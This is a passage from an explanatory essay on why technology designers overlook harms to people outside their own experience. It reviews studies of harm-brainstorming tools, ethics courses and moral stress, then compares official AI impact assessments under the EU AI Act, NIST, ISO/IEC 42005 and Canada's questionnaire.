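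Incentives and ignorance also reinforce each other. The Computing Community Consortium notes that the people who build a technology are often far removed from those it affects, who may easily see the harm. A team on a tight deadline won't spend a week talking to women's shelters, so it won't learn what abusers do with shared accounts. At its next meeting, the risk will seem too unlikely to justify a week's work, and the team may sincerely believe there is no problem.

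On this evidence, incentives and a lack of time explain why technologists seldom look for harm better than ignorance of other people's circumstances does. That ignorance better explains which harms they miss when they do look. Neither claim rests on a direct comparison. A company could make one by giving some teams extra time and a reward for finding harms, giving other teams an account of how violent partners use phones, and seeing which teams found more of the harms that later occurred.

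The missing-fact test can help tell the two explanations apart for an individual designer. Suppose she learns that a man found his former wife through the location sharing she designed. If she says she had never thought of a user like him, she needed to know more about the people her product would reach. If she says she raised the risk in March and her manager told her to wait until after the launch, more facts about violent men would not have helped her, though they might have helped her manager.

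## Trials of ways to help technologists see context

A designer who has never thought about violent former partners needs something beyond her own experience to make her consider them. Researchers have built and tested several aids, including language models that suggest who might get hurt, collections of past cases, consultations with people who know the setting, and university courses. A trial could measure whether people list more harms, list harms more relevant to the people the product will reach, or make better decisions afterwards. Most trials of tools have counted the harms, which is the easiest thing to measure. Some also asked raters to judge the harms, and a study of teaching measured how aware students were of ethical issues. None measured whether anyone made better decisions afterwards.

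### Harms suggested by a language model

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a tool for teams planning an AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the people and organisations that the system could affect. For hiring, these include the applicant, the applicant's family, the manager who relies on the result, and future applicants.
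2. The team chooses ways in which the system might go wrong, such as rejecting somebody who is qualified.
3. The tool combines the two lists into a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each failure. For each cell it writes an unfinished story, which asks the reader to imagine being that person, describes the failure and ends "you may be harmed because".
4. Online workers and a language model finish the stories.

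The researchers tried this on five imagined systems, for hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating social media and checking employees' messages for abusive language. Ninety-eight online workers and the language model GPT-3 produced 4,113 endings, and all but 7% described a sensible harm. The workers' endings and the model's tended to describe different kinds of harm. For social media, the workers' endings covered an average of 13.9 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3's covered 12.9, and the two together covered 18.5. Some of that gain comes from having more endings, because the combined list had six per story and each source alone had three. The experiment didn't compare teams that had the tool with teams that didn't.

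Nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, then each thought up harms for one of the systems unaided before looking through the tool's list. All nine found sensible harms in the list that they believed they would have missed. One had forgotten social media moderators and said, "I should have thought about them". This is a clear example of context neglect, because the specialist already knew that moderators have a stressful job and accepted that it mattered, but hadn't thought of it.

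The tool listed many harms, and the specialists considered some of them relevant. Nobody used it to make a decision. One specialist pointed out that with so many listed, the main work might become finding the few that a team could act on.

### Location sharing in the grid

AHA! was designed for systems that malfunction. Buçinca and colleagues accept that it can miss harms from systems that work as intended, or that somebody uses maliciously. For location sharing this gap would be serious, because the map is most dangerous to a woman in hiding when it is accurate. But the team chooses the columns, so a reviewer can add one for the map working properly and another for the owner turning it off. She might fill in the grid like this:

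| Who might be affected | The map shows the wrong place | The map shows the right place | The owner turns sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiker with a broken leg | Rescuers search the wrong valley | No obvious harm | Nobody knows where to start looking |
| A woman who has left a violent man | He threatens her over a place she never went to | He finds her new home | He gets an alert and threatens her |
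| The sister she is staying with | No obvious harm | He turns up at the sister's house | He rings the sister to find out where she is |
| A family in the next street | He hammers on the wrong door | No obvious harm | No obvious harm |

A reviewer who asked only what happens if the map fails would fill in just the first column, and might conclude that the app needs to be more accurate. Greater accuracy would help the hiker but make things worse for the woman. The sister's row shows that the app can endanger somebody who has never installed it and can't change its settings. The last column shows that an "off" button doesn't protect the woman if pressing it warns him.

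That column also helps with a design decision. If sharing stopped for everyone after a day unless the owner renewed it, the man would have less reason to be suspicious when it stopped. He could still demand that she renew it, so the design would only reduce the danger.

The reviewer has to decide which groups to list in the grid's rows. If she lists only users, their friends and the developers, every cell may look harmless. In the AHA! experiments, GPT-3 worked from a sample list that the researchers had based on real incidents, and the researchers then edited the lists it produced, so somebody still had to know that violent partners matter.

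### Prompts while people are building

A tool can help only if people use it. While designing a tool called Farsight, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (*FARSIGHT*, 2024) interviewed ten Google employees who wrote instructions for language models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing them, but none of the other six did. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) suggests using memorable stories to reach practitioners who think that responsible AI doesn't concern them. Farsight instead puts a warning in the program where people are already working. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, people who might be affected and possible harms, all of which the user can edit.

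The researchers tested it on 42 people from one large technology company. Each person first listed, without help, the harms of a program that summarises emails. They then used one of three aids, chosen at random, while working on a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed, again without help, the harms of a program that summarises articles.

| Aid used in the middle task | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
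|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| A simpler version of Farsight | 14 | +3.00 |
| A written guide to harms | 14 | −0.14 |

The written guide is a useful comparison because the people who used it also practised listing harms but didn't improve. Three of them listed fewer harms at the end, and the researchers suspect the guide had tired them. The main statistical tests compared each group with its own earlier results, not with the other groups. The study also took place in a single session, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted.

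At first, most participants looked for harms by starting from ways the software could fail. After using any of the aids, more of them started from who would use it and in what situation. Farsight did the most to make them think of people who don't use the software. One participant, who had been thinking only of Americans, said, "I hadn't even conceived of the government using this to monitor my phone".

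That suggests the harms became more relevant, but the trial's direct measure of quality showed no improvement. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, judged 989 harms from all the tasks for likelihood and severity, with three raters per harm. The average ratings barely changed, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their *kappa*, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this inconsistent, the trial could easily have missed a real improvement.

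Wang and colleagues think the raters' backgrounds may explain the disagreement. All seven had experience in responsible AI, but the researchers hadn't recruited people the programs might harm. A rater who has never had to hide from anyone may find it hard to judge how likely a stalker is to use a product, even if she knows a lot about AI.

### Help for whole teams

People usually assess a product's effects in teams, but AHA! and Farsight had not been tested with teams. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered an AI system that helps decide who gets a kidney transplant. Half the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which gave hints when asked, sorted ideas into groups and found real incidents.

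| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas but only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, they produced 10% more risks. Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering rated the AI-assisted teams' chatbot risks as somewhat more plausible (3.86 out of 5, against 3.56) and more severe (3.56, against 3.30). For the kidney system, plausibility and severity were about the same, but the AI-assisted teams' risks were more specific to that use.

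These raters agreed with one another much more than Farsight's did. But there is no reason to think they knew much about transplants, so they may have missed differences that a kidney doctor would notice. The small number of teams is a bigger problem. Three teams with the assistant and three without it worked on the chatbot, and two of each worked on the kidney system, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of any gap between the two groups.

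Workshop participants tended to think of risks that develop over time or affect society widely, whereas the assistant mostly suggested ways the model itself might go wrong. A team that relied heavily on the assistant might therefore spend too long on the first column of the location-sharing grid. Most teams didn't rely on it that much. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant, and participants mainly turned to it when stuck or short of time. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". Newer models might be more useful on specialised subjects, but it would take another trial to show that.

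### Collections of past cases

Designers can more easily dismiss a harm suggested by a language model than a report of a real incident. Farsight, for example, sometimes suggested that swindlers could use a maths tutoring program to explain investment schemes to their victims, and some participants found this unrealistic.

*BLIP* (2024) describes a website that collects reports of technology's undesirable consequences. Its developers searched 42,405 technology magazine articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality, and used software to pick out 2,616 that discussed such consequences. A language model then summarised these articles. The developers checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate.

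Nine computer scientists, three from each of three fields, listed undesirable consequences of technology in their own field. They first worked from memory, then searched online, and then used BLIP.

| Stage | New consequences, on average | Minutes spent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6.11 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.88 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.00 | 10.5 |

Everyone went through the stages in this order, which put BLIP at a disadvantage because participants had already listed the obvious consequences and run out of ideas. But picking items from a catalogue is easier than thinking of them, and unlike Farsight's trial, this one didn't test whether people could list more harms afterwards without the website. The trial's questions also covered a whole field, so a consequence counted even if it had nothing to do with what the researcher was building.

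A second study came closer to measuring relevance. Six doctoral students searched BLIP for consequences that mattered to their own projects, after the developers had added articles about their subfields. Each student bookmarked between 5 and 13 articles in about 13 minutes. Four agreed that the site was useful for considering the consequences of their own project, and two were neutral. The study had no comparison group, and the students themselves decided what was relevant.

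Even a real case helps only if the reader sees how it applies to her own work. Farsight showed people working on the toxic-text program a report about bias in software that detects positive and negative feeling. Some immediately realised that their own program might have the same bias, while others overlooked the report. Likewise, a map designer might read about a man who spied on his wife through a doorbell camera and think the case concerned only cameras. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool meant to help people make this connection by relating reported incidents to new designs.

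Collections also tend to miss harms that build up slowly, as the AI Incident Database does. And readers judge other harms against the collected cases. After twenty stories about suicide and fraud, a feature that shows a phone's location may seem mild, as Parducci's formula would predict. The BLIP studies didn't test whether reading the cases changed how serious people thought their own project's harms were.

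### People who know the setting

Developers can also ask people who know the setting. CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, published *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* by its director, Kristian Hammond. It recommends asking likely users to write scenarios about what could go well or badly, looking up past incidents, and changing an assumption about the product to see what follows. For example, Hammond imagines Facebook charging a subscription. It would then have less reason to keep people on the site for as long as possible, which suggests that the risk of addiction comes largely from the business model.

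Hammond credits recent work on scenario writing to Nicholas Diakopoulos, who has developed the method with Kimon Kieslich and Natali Helberger. A company building tools for newsrooms, for example, would ask journalists to write the scenarios, because they know a newsroom's goals and what matters there. Hammond recommends this but reports no trial of it.

For location sharing, a worker at a women's shelter could write about a new resident whose phone is still sharing her location. That story would fill several rows of the grid. The results depend on who writes the stories, though. A company that asked only hikers would get realistic stories, but only about rescues.

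Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a grid like AHA!'s to find out how people's answers depend on the setting and on the role of the person affected. The grid's columns are five ways in which bias can enter an AI system, such as training data that leave out part of the population, or use of the system for something its developers didn't intend. They combined these with four roles in diagnosing disease (patient, marginalised groups of patients, developer and healthcare institution) and four similar roles in hiring. This gave 40 vignettes (2 settings × 5 sources of bias × 4 roles).

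The researchers gave 251 students at two European universities a one-hour lecture on bias and harm. Each student then read two vignettes and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT judged all 40 vignettes. The grid included every harm chosen by at least half of those judging a vignette, or the most popular choice if no harm reached half. The harms that people associated with a bias varied with the setting and the role, so a team that studies only "biased AI" in general would miss these differences.

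ECHO doesn't show that those answers were right, or better than what a team would have found by another method. The 251 students read two vignettes each, so each vignette had only 12 or 13 readers on average, and one or two people could decide whether half of them chose a harm. The readers also chose from a fixed list, so they couldn't add a harm that wasn't on it. Most of them were computer science students under 26. Asking a healthy student to imagine being a patient may add some perspective, but imagining somebody's life for a few minutes can also mislead, as it did the people who wore blindfolds.

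### Teaching

Universities could try to teach the habit of looking for context before students start work. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of a one-semester course at an American university. Students discussed ethical theories and real cases of harm, and role-played product developers who had to make ethical decisions with little information.

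The researchers compared 67 students who had taken the course with 315 who hadn't. Each student imagined developing four products, such as facial recognition software. The first two descriptions didn't mention any ethical problem, while the other two did. Including descriptions that didn't mention a problem was a good choice, because designers at work rarely get a description that points one out.

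Students who had taken the course were more likely to see the situations as ethically important, averaging 5.77 against 5.20 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also thought the long-term consequences were harder to predict, and said they would be more likely to look for information and consult people with different experiences. They gave more weight to society's goals and less to the organisation's, but were more pessimistic about what developers usually care about.

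The researchers expected the difference between the groups to depend on whether the description mentioned the problem, but they found no significant evidence of this. They conclude that they did not show the course makes students better at anticipating harms that nobody has pointed out. The questions wouldn't have revealed much about that skill anyway, because a student can strongly agree that location sharing raises important ethical issues and still not think of a woman in hiding. The researchers also counted words such as "fairness" and "bias" in the students' descriptions of what a developer should consider. These words show that a student is thinking about ethics, but not that she has noticed who might get hurt.

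The course may not have caused the differences, because students chose to take it and may already have cared more about ethics. The researchers planned to compare answers before and after the course, but only 33 of the students who took it completed both surveys, so the main results come from the final survey.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a smaller study, tried out three existing impact assessment forms with 38 students on an elective course about AI and society. The students took roles such as product manager, and each team filled in one of the forms for an imagined video chatbot, which was either for general use or for interviewing job candidates. The study concludes that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms. But in questionnaires afterwards, the students criticised the forms' format and content, and questioned how well such an exercise could foresee harms.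 These opinions don't show what the students would notice in a real job.

### Checking a list against what happened

None of these trials compared the listed harms with harms that later occurred. In the football diary study, the researchers did compare the fans' forecasts with how they actually felt.

One way to do this for technology would be to give designers a description of an older product whose harms are already on record and ask them to predict its harms. Suppose the record has ten kinds of harm. One team lists 20 harms, 4 of which are on the record, and another lists 8, of which 6 are. The second team found 60% of the recorded harms, while the first found only 40%. About 25% of the second team's warnings don't match anything on the record, compared with 80% of the first team's. Counting only the number of harms listed would still rank the first team higher.

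In such a test, a warning may be sound even if the harm hasn't happened yet or no journalist has reported it. The designers must not know the product's history, or hindsight will make the harms look obvious. Language models pose the same problem because their training data may cover that history. A tool could then score well by repeating what happened and still do badly with a new product.

Even an accurate list of harms doesn't guarantee a better decision. After using Farsight, one participant talked of reconsidering whether the program was worth developing, which is the kind of effect these tools are meant to have. But people often predict their own behaviour badly when nothing is at stake, and the trial didn't track what participants did back at their jobs.

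### The strain of seeing more harm

Some of Farsight's users found it unpleasant to use. One felt overwhelmed by the number of possible harms, and another felt anxious because there seemed to be no way to stop people misusing the program. Farsight showed harms without suggesting what to do about them, and the researchers later added links to safety advice.

Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, observed a similar problem in a technical team in a large European city whose government had developed its own ethics toolkit and spent years working it into its operations. Using the toolkit made the team less sure who was responsible for what and who had the right to decide. It also made moral problems more visible, and team members had to cope with anxiety and frustration that neither the toolkit's designers nor the city had planned for.

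The researchers call this *moral stress*, a psychology term for the unease people feel when they doubt they can meet their moral obligations. Studies of nurses link it to lack of time, unsupportive managers and restrictive policies. If nobody deals with it, nurses may give worse care, avoid morally difficult situations or leave their jobs. The city study followed one organisation and had no comparison group, so it can't show how common moral stress is among technologists. But the city put unusual effort into its toolkit, so a company that only sends its staff a checklist seems unlikely to do better.

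In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, by contrast, people who discussed the companionship chatbot with AI help reported less anxiety than those without it (1.77 out of 5 against 2.47) and more confidence in assessing risks. This may be because the assistant also helped them think of ways to reduce the risks. However, the AI-assisted teams also felt more comfortable using the chatbot themselves or recommending it to a friend. That would be reasonable if their solutions worked, but nobody had built or tested any of them, so a tool for finding harms could end up reassuring people about a dangerous product.

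The workshop teams could propose any solution because they weren't going to build the chatbot. A designer whose manager tells her to wait until after the launch to fix a harm is under more stress, and if that happens often enough, she may stop looking for harms. So a company that gives its teams these tools also needs to decide who can delay a launch.

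## Official impact assessments and what they ask about context

Governments and standards bodies have tried to make looking for harms a routine duty, so that it doesn't depend on a particular designer thinking of it. Their main method is the *impact assessment*, a structured written account of whom a project may harm or help, and how. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's rules on automated decisions both require some organisations to write one. Both cover only certain uses of AI and automation, so neither would apply to an ordinary location-sharing feature. A better example is a program that a software company sells to a town council for scoring housing benefit applications.

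### What the forms ask

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern *high-risk* systems. These include AI that keeps regulated products such as lifts safe, and AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The Act calls a company that puts a system on the market its *provider*, and an organisation that uses the system a *deployer*.

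Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when deployers use the system as intended, and estimate the risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". When choosing safeguards, it must consider the "presumable context" of use and how much training the deployer is likely to have. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The software company therefore has to anticipate what kind of council will buy its program.

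Article 27 gives the deployer a separate task. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things that some deployers must describe before they first use a high-risk system:

1. the process in which they will use it
2. how long and how often they will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect "in the specific context"
4. the specific risks of harm to those people
5. how humans will oversee it
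6. what they will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The third and fourth items come closest to the questions a location-sharing reviewer should ask. But the article doesn't require any particular level of detail. A council could write "applicants for housing benefit" or "farm workers who change address several times a year", and only the second would help anyone foresee a problem.

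*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) notes that the Act calls for an account of a particular use rather than of a model or dataset. The paper describes a use by its purpose, the AI's capability, the sector, the deployer and the people affected. Unlike Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, this list has no separate entry for the terms people agreed to.

Outside Europe, the best-known guide is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. One of its four functions, *Map*, covers context. The organisation records the system's purposes, the settings where people will use it, the laws and norms there, who the users are and what they expect, and the possible effects on individuals and communities. It estimates the likelihood and size of each effect from past uses in similar contexts, public incident reports and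 comments from outsiders. By the end, it should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is also voluntary and gives guidance on AI impact assessments. An organisation that follows it records the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, the places and languages in which it will operate, the constraints of that environment, and the benefits and harms to people the system affects directly or indirectly.

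The most exact form is Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that want to automate administrative decisions, wholly or partly. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Before starting, departments should find out the context of use and the demographics, needs and barriers of the people subject to the decision. The questions cover topics such as disability, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether anyone can reverse it.

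The answers give a project a risk score of up to 169 points, and its percentage of that maximum puts it in one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score, so a project can look safer when the team knows less about the people affected. Suppose a federal benefits program would score 90 points if the team knew everything about its applicants. That is 53%, which counts as Level III, or high impact. If the team doesn't know the answers to questions worth six of those points, the program scores 84, which is just under 50% and counts as Level II, or moderate impact.

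The score can also fall by 15% if a project earns at least 62 of the 77 points for safeguards (80%). Consulting people is worth up to 10 of those points and the other safeguards up to 67, so a team could earn the full reduction without any points for consultation. Other rules would still require it to consult the department's lawyers.

Company forms tend to be looser. Microsoft publishes a one-page, unscored table of questions for people planning a technology. It would suit the location-sharing feature, and its questions include "What context will the technology likely be used in?", who will use the technology directly, and whom else it will affect. A team that thought only about the likely context would write about families and hikers, but the table also includes "What use-cases are most likely to cause harm?" and "For who?" Those questions could lead the team to consider the woman in hiding,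 if someone on it knows how violent partners behave.

### When the European rules start to apply

Articles 9 and 27 are not yet in force for anyone. They were due to apply to the listed sensitive uses from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The timetable is now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent |
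| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 27, for the listed sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 9, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties, for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delay is partly because the technical standards that companies need are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

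The rules will not apply to other systems already on sale when the rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design. Using a system in a new setting can change the harm it does as much as redesigning it can, but doesn't count as a change of design.

The ban that has just taken effect depends on context, so the same image generator can be lawful for a medical purpose or with the person's consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make the banned images, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't built in adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them.

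### The maker and the deployer each know half

Suppose the company that wrote the housing benefit program developed it with data from large cities, and the program treats three changes of address in a year as a warning sign. The town council knows that hundreds of local farm workers move with the harvest, but it doesn't know about the rule, and the company doesn't know about the farm workers. Both could write careful assessments without predicting that the program will delay the farm workers' benefits.

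The problem is worse for a general-purpose tool such as a chatbot, because its maker can't list all the settings where people might use it. Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that regulators also depend on a project's creators to cooperate, because assessments rely on expertise and information that only the creators have.

The instruments divide the work in different ways:

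| Instrument | The maker's share | The share of the organisation using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Assesses the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and writes instructions | Assesses the effects in its own setting, if Article 27 covers it |
| NIST's Map function | Documents the settings it expects | Documents its own setting |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Can follow the guidance for what it sells | Can follow the same guidance for what it uses |
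| Canada's questionnaire | Has no form to fill in | Answers every question, including those about the algorithm |
| Microsoft's table | Answers every question | Has no part |

The AI Act is the only one of these that gives providers and deployers different legal duties, but it leaves gaps. Under Article 9, the provider has to deal only with risks that it can reduce through design or by giving deployers adequate information. Article 27 requires an impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to check people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A private employer who uses AI to sort job applicants doesn't have to write this assessment, although data protection law may require a different one. Deployers that must write one may, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work,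 but if the council copies the company's assessment, it will leave out the farm workers.

The Act also covers people who put a tool to a new use. If a firm adapts an ordinary chatbot to decide who gets benefits, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Under the July changes, the chatbot's original maker must give the firm technical documents, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. The maker is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a maker who never wanted its chatbot used for benefit decisions, but a firm that ignores the warning has to assess a tool it may not be able to examine.

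When Canadian departments buy software, the official instructions tell them to check whether the licence limits their ability to test the system. If it does, they may have to answer "unknown" to questions about the algorithm, and an unknown answer gets the lowest score.

### What completed assessments show

Researchers have studied few completed assessments in detail, and there is hardly any evidence about whether assessments change projects. Canada's are easier to study because its departments have to publish them, but there are few. In 2024, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 since the rule began in 2019. Nearly half of those published by then concerned the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so even a full review would largely reflect how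 one department works.

People interviewed by the World Privacy Forum said that IT departments had often filled in the early forms, and that technical experts without a background in law or human rights might be poorly equipped to do this. They thought the immigration department's forms had improved since it brought in staff from other fields. That is plausible, but it is the opinion of people involved, not the result of comparing the forms.

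The department's own evidence is about compliance. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for parliament, reports a perfect score on the government's questions about following the rule. A department can follow the rule fully and still overlook a group that its system will hurt. Independent experts might notice the omission when they review the assessment and its supporting documents before the system goes into use, a process described in a Government of Canada guide (2025).

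*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines one completed Canadian form, for a tool that assesses reviews of employees. The paper found little discussion of why the system might have bad effects. The form began with yes/no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", which left no room to explain. One completed form can't represent the others, but every department answers the same questionnaire.

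*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault in the register of AI systems that Canada's government published in November 2025. It analysed all 409 entries and found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, to save time or money. The entries described the technology but left out much of the context, including how much staff rely on their own judgement, what training they need and how they deal with uncertain results. These gaps are less surprising in an inventory than they would be in an assessment. But a reader who wants to know how a system could hurt somebody may find its effects in one document and its workings in another, with nothing to connect them.

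*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Dutch trial of a form that teams fill in by discussion, weighing an algorithm's expected benefits against its effects on fundamental rights. Facilitators guided 15 assessments at public organisations, including city councils, the tax authority and the education inspectorate. Participants who had doubted the form's value were pleasantly surprised, and valued hearing from colleagues in other roles. But they didn't always know when an answer was good enough, and they worried that people would end up ticking boxes without much thought.

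The Dutch organisations volunteered, and the facilitators struggled to find enough of them, so these teams were probably keener than most. The findings are anonymous, so readers cannot check how specific any team was about the people affected. In their summary, Straatman and colleagues report new insights and better discussions, but give no example of an algorithm that a team changed or dropped.

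In the largest study, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with people who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online company, to study the difficulties practitioners have with assessments. According to a Berkman Klein Center summary (2024), they concluded that companies should treat an assessment as something that changes with the needs of the people using it, not as a checklist or a complete record of what could go wrong. That might make assessments more useful to a team, but it would also make them harder for an outsider to compare.

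The timing of an assessment affects whether it can change anything. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on older kinds of assessment, such as health and environmental ones, found several studies reporting that assessments came too late, after the main decisions. One study found that some results never reached the decision-makers because the assessment wasn't finished in time. The review also notes that few studies recorded when the assessments took place. AI assessments may also come too late, especially when a council first hears about a program from a salesman.

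Outside pressure makes it even harder to tell what an assessment achieved. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article covered the pilot during the assessment. If a city changes its plans after such coverage, it may be reacting to the article rather than the assessment. Young and Kneese think the most important question about any assessment is how the organisation responds to the findings.

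Canada could help to answer that question with little extra work. Departments already have to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design and again before the system goes into use, but they publish the second version as the final result. If they published both, researchers could see whether a team had added a safeguard, consulted a new group or narrowed the program's use in between. Researchers would still have to ask the team why, since a budget cut can also narrow a program. They would also need to know about projects that departments abandoned after the first version, because the assessment may have done the most good in those cases.
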